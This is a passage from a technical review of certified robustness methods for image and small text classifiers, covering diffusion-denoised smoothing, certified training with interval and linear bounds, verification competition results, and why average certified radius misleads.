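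On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the method reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, although nobody had trained or adjusted either network for the purpose. The advantage disappeared at large radii, and at radius 3 the method certified 13.1% of pictures, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model "hallucinates" content from the wrong class.

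Some of the 14 points came from a better classifier, BEiT, a large vision transformer pretrained on more data than the earlier certified networks. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists 70.2% at the same radius, in a comparison table, for a large transformer with ordinary smoothing and no denoiser. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran the diffusion method with a weaker classifier, whose clean accuracy was 81.35% compared with BEiT's 88.6%. Certified accuracy fell to 61.0%.

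### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2022

Later methods mostly try to make the classifier cope better with denoised pictures, or to do without a separate denoiser.

Lei and colleagues take the second route. They pretrain one encoder to produce similar features for the same picture at neighbouring noise levels and different features for different pictures. They then fine-tune it on labelled noisy pictures, separately for each σ. Each resulting network classifies a noisy copy in one pass.

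Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the diffusion model and retrain the classifier. They show that the denoised picture equals the clean one plus an error,

$$\hat x=x+\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

where ε is the noise that was added and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. The classifier therefore receives pictures unlike those it was trained on, which statisticians call covariate shift. For each training picture, they follow gradients to find noise whose denoised result confuses the classifier, and then train on that result. This is a form of adversarial training, although the search is over the noise and not over small changes to the picture.

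The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, no denoiser (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising with BEiT (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
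| Dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The rows do not give a clear ranking of the methods. DiffSmooth, which adds a second round of noise after denoising, has the highest score at radius 0.5, but Deng and colleagues report that score for a large transformer. When Lei and colleagues reran DiffSmooth with their weaker classifier, it reached only 62.2%. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so each of their scores has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

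Most of these rows also combine several classifiers, because researchers customarily certify a network at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius. The 71.1% in the 2022 row comes from σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Dual smoothing, by Sun and colleagues, chooses σ for each picture, so its row describes a single usable classifier. In their ImageNet tests, however, plain diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, all higher than dual smoothing, but 0% at radius 2.0.

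CIFAR-10 scores at radius 0.5 are lower. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% with a ready-made classifier and 65.5% after fine-tuning it on denoised images, while Lei and colleagues reached 61.4%. Deng and colleagues report 96.0% with small trainable modules added to a frozen transformer. This is so far above the others that the task may be different. For instance, if they enlarged the images to 224 pixels across before adding noise, a radius of 0.5 would be only about 0.07 on the original images.

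### What a certificate costs

Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, and the usual 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 picture, through both the diffusion model and the classifier. One A100 graphics card processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second, so each picture took about two minutes.

Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same hardware, using 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture. Diffusion denoising took 3 minutes 52 seconds. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote over five denoised versions of each copy, took more than 52 minutes and scored 64.6% at radius 0.5. A smaller version of Lei and colleagues' own network took 6 seconds and scored 62.6%.

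*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method with deterministic proofs, lists this computation as one of two basic limits of smoothing. The other is the small chance of a false certificate, which the paper describes as unacceptable for the most security-critical uses.

Denoising and voting also lower ordinary accuracy. BEiT labels 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its own. With these steps added, it labelled 82.8% correctly at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

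### Denoiser or representation?

A researcher could compare ordinary encoders by putting the same denoiser in front of each and certifying them all, which would give every network a score well above zero. But the certificate depends on the classifier only through the labels it gives to denoised images. Two classifiers that agree on those images get identical certificates, even if one is much easier to fool when an adversary attacks it directly.

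In an extreme case, the denoiser could recognise the object in the noisy picture and output a stock photograph of it. Any classifier that labelled those photographs correctly would then get the same score, so the score would measure only the denoiser. Real denoisers also do some of the classification. The stability loss explicitly trains a denoiser to preserve labels, and Carlini and colleagues remark that many-step denoising shifts part of the classification task to the denoiser, because it determines how the picture is filled in.

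Their CIFAR-10 experiments come closest to a direct test. They compare a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset, using the same diffusion model for both.

| | Wide-ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures, without smoothing | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Certified at 0.5, as downloaded | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Certified at 0.5, after fine-tuning | 63.8% | 65.5% |
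| Certified at 1.0, as downloaded | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| Certified at 1.0, after fine-tuning | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Even with the same denoiser, the transformer led the Wide-ResNet by 7.3 points at radius 0.5. Brief fine-tuning on denoised images reduced that lead to 1.7 points, and at radius 1.0 it put the Wide-ResNet slightly ahead. Most of the original gap therefore reflected how well each network tolerated the denoiser's mistakes, which is also how Carlini and colleagues explain the transformer's lead.

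A better denoiser also narrowed the gap between the two networks, without any fine-tuning. At σ = 1.0, after one-step denoising, the Wide-ResNet labelled 35.8% of denoised pictures correctly and the transformer 50.8%. When Carlini and colleagues instead used a sampler that runs the diffusion model 35 times per picture and adds no fresh noise, the Wide-ResNet scored 53.8% and the transformer 54.0%. These are accuracies on denoised pictures, not certified scores, but the certificates depend on such accuracies.

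Other experiments held the classifier fixed and changed the denoiser. At σ = 0.5, the same transformer labelled 60.1% of pictures correctly when the denoiser was a diffusion model trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it was one trained on the full range of noise levels. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) kept BEiT and the diffusion model and changed only the denoising procedure. They let the original picture guide several denoising steps but limited how much information about it each step could use, so that a certificate still applied. At σ = 1.5, the share of pictures with a correct, certified label at radius zero rose from 38.4% to 46.8%. At σ = 1.0, the simpler one-step method did slightly better, with 62.0% against 60.4%. The test used 250 pictures, so only the difference at σ = 1.5 is large enough to take seriously.

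Fine-tuning the classifier can change the score just as much, even with the same denoiser and architecture. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The pretrained model scored 45.2%, which rose to 57.0% after training on ordinary denoised pictures and to 62.8% after their gradient search. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, updated only about 1% of a classifier's parameters. They left out hallucinated pictures, trained on denoised ones that the classifier could still recognise, and added an adversarial loss. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, their certified accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the 2022 method. Such a small update probably taught the classifier to use its existing features on slightly distorted pictures, rather than giving it a much better representation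 of ordinary ones.

These shifts of 10 to 18 points are about as large as the 17.2-point gap between VIB and NIB in Jeong and colleagues' comparison. If that gap had been measured with a shared denoiser, it could have come entirely from the networks' different tolerance of denoising errors. None of these experiments compared training objectives on one architecture, as a study of representations needs to do. Such a study could fine-tune every network on denoised images in the same way, then repeat the certification with a second denoiser. A ranking that stayed the same after both steps would be much better evidence about the features.

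### Denoising for DINOv2

An image can often be classified correctly even if a denoiser blurs it, so classification doesn't test how well the denoiser preserves detail. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tests diffusion denoising on classification and on three tasks that need more detail: segmentation, estimating the distance of every point in a room, and finding photographs of the same building. It uses DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, with a separate output layer trained for each task. It compares a low-noise and a high-noise setting, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 if the diffusion model used its standard noise schedule.

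The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and ran for 50 steps, and some included the denoiser. The table shows the smallest DINOv2 model's worst result under any of the attacks.

| Task | No defence, clean | Low noise, clean | Low noise, attacked | High noise, clean | High noise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Segmentation score | 79.3 | 79.0 | 12.4 | 61.3 | 52.4 |
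| Retrieval score | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 1.1 |

Low-noise denoising barely affects performance on clean pictures but gives almost no protection. Classification accuracy was 46.3% under an attack that did not account for the denoiser, and zero under one that denoised at every step. High-noise denoising protects much more but makes performance on clean pictures much worse, even for larger models. The largest DINOv2 lost 14 points of classification accuracy on clean pictures, and its depth error rose by 57%.

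The strongest attack lowered classification accuracy by another 16 points, so Belousov and colleagues are generous in describing the high-noise defence as remarkably effective against every attack they tried. Each attack step used the gradient from a single random draw of the noise, and averaging gradients over many draws would probably lower accuracy further.

These results are not certified, because Belousov and colleagues describe denoising a picture and making one prediction, without a vote. Even with a vote, the certified radius would be too small. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 3/255 is a change with an ℓ2 length of about 4.6, while 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 1.0 certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 3.8.

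They also compared DINOv2's features for clean pictures with its features for the denoised versions. In the high-noise setting, the cosine similarity was only about 0.6, even without an attack. They had trained their output layers on clean features, so retraining those layers on denoised pictures might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for the Wide-ResNet. But a certificate computed at this noise level would still be based on features quite different from the ones people normally use DINOv2 for.

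## Networks trained to be provable: how far proofs fall below attacks

A smoothing certificate applies to a majority vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input, sometimes denoised first, while most published attacks target a network without the vote. Certified training avoids this mismatch by producing an ordinary deterministic network whose answers an algorithm can prove stable. Researchers attack and certify that same network, so its worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

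*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced one such method, AD-CERT, in June 2026. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, its network had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. The gap of 3.31 points is small because the training prepares the network for the verifier, the program that searches for the proof.

### A box around two neurons

At each layer, interval bound propagation (IBP) turns the ranges of the inputs into ranges for the outputs. If the inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, its outputs have

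$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

Take a network with one input x, which the adversary may set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The margin, m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2, is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's. The prediction is stable if m stays above zero.

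1. Before the ReLUs, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and x lies between −1 and 1.
2. After them, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible margin is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and IBP issues no certificate.

The real margin never falls below 0.2. IBP combined the lowest value of h₁, which requires x to be −0.5 or less, with the highest value of h₂, which requires x to be 1. It keeps a range for each neuron but does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same input.

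In a deep network this error compounds. If every neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, each layer can multiply the half-width by 10, and three layers can multiply it by 1,000. The ReLUs limit some of that growth, but the final ranges are often so wide that they allow any label to have the highest score.

### Straight lines and separate cases

Linear relaxation keeps track of the input. A neuron is called unstable if the range of its input z, from l to u, includes both negative and positive numbers, so that the ReLU could be off or on. The verifier encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

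$$\lambda z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

In the example, using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives

$$m\ \ge\ \lambda(x+0.5)-\tfrac12(x+1)+0.2.$$

With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2 + x/2, which can fall to −0.3. With λ = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.05 for every input. CROWN, a widely used form of linear relaxation, sets each slope by a fixed rule, which here gives λ = 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and would find λ = 0.5.

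A bound of −0.05 still doesn't prove the prediction stable, so the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem at an unstable neuron and bounds each case separately. If x is at least 0, both neurons are on and the margin is exactly 0.7. If x is at most 0, h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the prediction stable.

The problem is NP-complete, and n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds keep the number manageable because the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bound is positive.

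The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. The β refers to extra parameters that add each case's conditions, such as "x is at least 0", to the linear bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the latest annual competition. It is a complete certifier in principle, but its search often stops at a time limit.

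### Training with the box in the loss

IBP's looseness matters less if the network has learned to keep its ranges narrow. IBP training computes the loss from the worst scores the box allows, the lowest for the correct label and the highest for every other label. Training can reduce this loss only by narrowing the box or moving it away from the wrong labels.

IBP gives the loosest of these bounds but the best training results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Training with IBP alone still lowers accuracy a lot. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an IBP-trained network classified only 48.51% of unaltered images correctly.

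Recent methods therefore mix IBP with adversarial training. AD-CERT starts from a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training, and trains a student with the same seven-layer architecture. With w for the weight on IBP, the loss is

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+w\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first term trains the student to give an altered picture the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The second is the IBP loss. Their sum is not a valid bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks only the finished network.

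| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The networks in all three rows were trained on adversarial examples, so they are not in the same category as OPL or the bottleneck encoders.

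### Where the gap comes from

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the gap at 2/255 is 331 images for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof. AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for some of them, and the verifier's bounds may have been too loose to prove robustness for others. The table alone doesn't show how many belong to each group.

For each correctly classified picture, the researchers ran AutoAttack first, then IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound, with up to 400 seconds for the last stage and 1,000 seconds in total. Branch and bound can also find adversarial examples, so reporting how many of the 331 ended that way, and how many ran out of time, would give a better upper bound.

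Ladner and colleagues publish such counts for six other networks, which Kaulen trained with a related method. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 66.04% of the pictures and timed out on 6.58%. If it settled every other picture, worst-case accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but could well be more robust.

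More computation would shrink these ranges, but certification already takes most of the computing time. Certifying AD-CERT's network at 2/255 took about three days on part of an A100 graphics card, roughly ten times as long as training it.

The gap also depends on how much accuracy the developers are willing to give up. It is narrowest at 8/255, where AD-CERT put a weight of 0.5 on the IBP loss, compared with 0.01 at 2/255. The student at 8/255 was easy to certify, but its clean accuracy was almost 20 points lower than its teacher's, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 5.3 points lower. On TinyImageNet, lowering the weight raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

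### What a failed certificate means

The teacher for the 2/255 network kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4 points more than its student. The paper reports the teacher's certified accuracy as approximately zero. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Ten failures are weak evidence even about the verifier, because one that could certify a quarter of all pictures would still fail on all ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. They are weaker evidence about the teacher, because failing to find a proof within the time limit does not show that an adversarial example exists. The teacher's worst-case accuracy could be close to 72%, while the student's cannot exceed 68.39%. Anyone choosing between them by certified accuracy would pick the student, which leads by 65 points but might be the less robust network.

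These methods also usually give ordinarily trained networks a certified accuracy near zero, for two reasons. At the usual budgets, these networks have adversarial examples for most pictures, so no sound verifier could certify those pictures. At smaller budgets, many pictures may be safe, but ordinary training doesn't keep the ranges narrow or the neurons stable, so the bounds are too loose to prove it. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

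In another of the paper's experiments, a student learned to imitate the 2/255 teacher on clean pictures only. It kept 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. The researchers did not try to certify the student, but the teacher had no certificates, so the student would probably have had none either. Certified accuracy would then not have shown the difference between them.

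A failed proof is far more informative when the verifier finds an adversarial example. The competition included three traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights, whose description mentions no training for robustness. No tool proved any prediction stable across 45 combinations of network, picture and budget. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of them, so most of the predictions were in fact unstable. The other nine are undecided.

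Mangal and colleagues recommend certification mainly as part of training. They point out that certifying a network afterwards gives much lower scores and that the faster verifiers need a network made to work with them. Their recommendation suits someone building a classifier, but someone comparing encoders that other people have already trained has reason to expect little from these methods.

### Ranking by provability

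Even among networks built for certification, those that suit the verifier better score higher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains the student network to copy the teacher's internal features instead of its label probabilities. Both students had the same teacher, training procedure and verifier.

| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
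|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than CC-DIST's, but CC-DIST's accuracy under attack is 1.6 points higher. Each network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. CC-DIST's range contains AD-CERT's, so either network could be the more robust. The same reversal occurred on TinyImageNet.

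A tool called Relusplitter makes the dependence on the verifier explicit. It takes a network and produces another that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. One way to do this uses a neuron that is always on and so passes its input z along unchanged. For any constant c,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-z)+c.$$

If c lies inside the range of z, the verifier must handle two unstable neurons instead of one stable one. The old and new networks have the same adversarial examples, so any difference in their certified accuracy comes from the verifier. Strong verifiers can overcome the added difficulty. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in a set made from original and altered networks, while a deliberately simple tool without branch and bound solved 43%.

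Some rankings are still certain because one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT's network scored 36.69% under AutoAttack, so SortNet is more robust there. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT's network is more robust, because its certified accuracy of 28.19% exceeds even SortNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is 25.69%.

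The same check can separate much closer scores. The researchers trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST students at 8/255 from four teachers. With two of the teachers, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was higher than CC-DIST's AutoAttack accuracy, by 0.08 and 0.41 points. With the other two it was slightly lower, so the check can't show which student has the higher worst-case accuracy. Even the first two results apply only to those particular networks on one test set. The 0.08-point difference is eight pictures, and another training run could reverse it.

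### How large a network can be

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. A tool solves a problem if it proves a property or finds a valid counterexample. The table shows the winner's results on image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
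| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The first three sets exclude problems that a basic verifier could already solve, so these shares are not certified accuracies. They still show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. Even in a large network, changing one pixel leaves most neurons with a narrow range.

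Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply values together and use functions more complicated than a ReLU. The two in the competition had two or three layers each, and their perturbation budget was only 1/255. ViT-S, the transformer that Jeong and colleagues certified by smoothing, has about 22 million parameters, roughly 300 times as many. Certificates for encoders of that size still depend on smoothing.

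Kaulen also turned his six certified networks into a set of 60 problems, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had previously timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Ladner and colleagues' report calls complete verification a major bottleneck for certified training, since a better network is of limited use if proving that it is better takes too much computation.

Writing a verifier has become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers.

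Checking a verifier's proofs is harder. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. The designers had removed pictures with known adversarial examples from the vision transformer set, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

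### Changes that no norm ball contains

All of these proofs cover an adversary who may change every pixel value a little. Mangal and colleagues describe the usual objection that this adversary is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real attacks can change some pixels by far more than 8/255. Researchers have shown that specially made glasses or T-shirts can fool face recognition, and that patches on a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The adversary is also too strong, because few real attackers can set every pixel value that reaches the classifier, although the norm ball assumes they can.

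Harmless changes can also fall outside the ball. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes any pixel on a border between black and white by the full brightness range. A network certified at 2/255 for every test picture could still fail when the camera moves slightly.

Mangal and colleagues reply that stability within a small norm ball is a minimum requirement. If a classifier gives different labels to two pictures that a person cannot tell apart, it is relying on something it should ignore, whether or not a real attacker would exploit it. They also argue that nobody can write down the set of all pictures that look alike to a person. A second network could measure the similarity, but an adversary might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. A verifier can analyze a norm ball exactly, even though the ball is a crude measure of similarity.

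The reply is convincing as a reason to require stability at very small budgets, but less so at 8/255, where Fort found pictures whose apparent content had changed. Mangal and colleagues agree that a classifier need not keep its label in such cases. The reply also does not support ranking models for general use, because two networks that both meet a minimum may differ in every other respect. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which robustness within a norm ball also improved robustness to other changes, but Jeong and colleagues cite findings on ordinary corruptions that suggest the opposite. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, similarly cautions that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not imply.

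Verifiers can handle some other changes if a few numbers describe them. For rotations, researchers bound the angle instead of the pixel values. Two sets of problems in the competition also start from changes that a few numbers describe, but only the first has the verifier bound those numbers directly:

- In one, a generative network shears handwritten digits, and the verifier bounds the numbers that control it. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only pictures that the generative network can produce.
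- The other covers a camera moving inside a room. Its designers worked out the range of values that each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier works with those pixel ranges. The winner proved 93 of 100 predictions stable, but for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Sentences have no agreed budget

Researchers have not agreed on which changes to a text a robustness proof should cover. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves a sentence's meaning, while adding "not" usually reverses it, though both are small edits. The designers of safeNLP, a set of language problems in the 2026 competition, note that their field has no commonly accepted benchmarks.

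They built their own set of allowed changes. First, they generated variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Next, they used an existing encoder, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a list of numbers, which they used in 30-dimensional form. Finally, they drew the smallest box around each sentence's variants. They then checked whether a small classifier labels every point in the box correctly. The classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine.

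These classifiers are now easy to verify because each has only about 4,000 parameters. Both leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

The results are harder to interpret than those for pictures. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rephrasing of the sentence may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong, but the encoder may not map any sentence to that point. The share of proofs is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy over all rephrasings, and the share without counterexamples is not an upper bound. Both are exact results about the box, but a verifier cannot check how well the box represents the meaning of a sentence.

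## What average scores conceal

A certificate applies to one input, but published scores combine hundreds or thousands of certificates into one number, which can mislead even if every certificate is valid. One example is the average certified radius, which researchers who train networks for randomised smoothing have used since 2020 to measure progress. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should stop. Of the 13 conference papers it surveyed, ten claimed a new best result with a customised network. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

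To compute the average, an evaluator adds up the certified radii of the pictures that the smoothed classifier g gets right, counts zero for the rest, and divides by the number of test pictures:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

Suppose an adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and an evaluator tests two classifiers on ten pictures, both smoothed with σ = 0.5.

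| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with the right label | 4 | 9 |
| Certified radius on each of them | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Average certified radius | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| Certified accuracy at 1.0 | 40% | 0% |

Model A correctly labels every noisy copy of four pictures, but it gets the other six pictures wrong even without an attack. Model B correctly labels about 88% of the noisy copies of nine pictures. Model B is certainly more robust at a budget of 0.5, yet Model A has the higher average certified radius. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so guarantees between 0.5 and 1.9 raise Model A's score even though they are of no use against this adversary.

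### A constant classifier with a high average

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier can reach any average certified radius even if its output doesn't depend on the image, for example if it always returns the most common of K labels.

1. Every noisy copy gets the same label. With N votes and error rate α, the lower bound on that label's share is α^(1/N), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
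2. At least one test picture in K has this label, so the average radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K.
3. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. The average exceeds any target M once

$$N>\frac{\log\alpha}{\log\Phi(MK/\sigma)}.$$

The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.

The average rises slowly with N. With ten equally common labels, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, 100,000 votes give an average of 0.38, and reaching 0.5 would take about 24 million. Adding noise raises the average without more votes, because this classifier ignores the noise. At σ = 2.5, 100,000 votes give 0.95, which is higher than the average for any trained network in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, where σ was at most 1.0.

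A classifier that gives every input the same label can receive valid robustness certificates, since its answer never changes. Cullen and colleagues use a similar example to show that a certificate can be useless, because it proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both certified and correct, so a constant classifier cannot score above 10% on ten equally common labels.

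The number of votes can also change which model has the higher average. On a task with two equally common labels, Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. At σ = 1, the constant classifier averages 0.565 against the other's 0.544 with 50 votes, 0.750 against 0.756 with 100, and 0.913 against 0.909 with 200. With 100,000 votes, the averages would be about 1.91 and 1.26.

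Easy pictures dominate the average because the radius rises fastest when the vote is already nearly unanimous:

$$\frac{dR}{dp_A}=\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

At the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify, the certified radius rises more than 1,000 times as steeply with the share of correct votes as it does when the vote is evenly split. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% on one picture adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0% to 76% on another.

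### Raising the average by neglecting hard pictures

To test whether this bias matters in practice, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures with three changes that favour easy ones:

- Partway through training, they discarded pictures whose noisy copies the network usually got wrong.
- They showed the network the remaining pictures more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
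- They searched for noise that caused mistakes, keeping its ℓ2 length equal to that of a random draw.

They discarded 20% of the training set at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0. The table compares their results at σ = 0.5 with those of CAT-RS, the method that previously had the highest average.

| Training | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
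| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 27.1% |
| With the three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 29.0% |

The network with the highest average is 9.4 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the one trained on plain noise, but its guarantees at large radii are much better. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress there. Plain noise has a small lead at radius 0.25 in this table, but someone who needs protection only at that radius would do better with less noise. With σ = 0.25, training with the three changes gives a certified accuracy of 69.1% at that radius, compared with 66.7% for plain noise.

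At this noise level, the search for harmful noise reduced accuracy more than discarding pictures did. Used alone, the search lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4%, while discarding alone left it at 68.4% and raised the average to 0.627. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

The margins of the new records are also small. At σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues' main table lists an average of 0.564 for their method and 0.562 for CAT-RS, but their method's mean over three training runs was 0.561.

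### What to report with a certified score

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting, for a fixed number of votes and error rate, the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. This is already customary for ImageNet scores. It shows what a training method can achieve when the user chooses the radius in advance, but a comparison of particular models should give a separate curve for each noise level σ.

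*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how the accuracy lost by using fewer votes depends on the chosen radius and on how vote shares are distributed across pictures. A reader who has only the final score therefore cannot correct it for a different number of votes. Sun and colleagues solve this in their second recommendation, which asks researchers to publish the distribution of vote shares, measured with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and to call one model better only if it has more pictures above every vote-share threshold from 50% to 100%.

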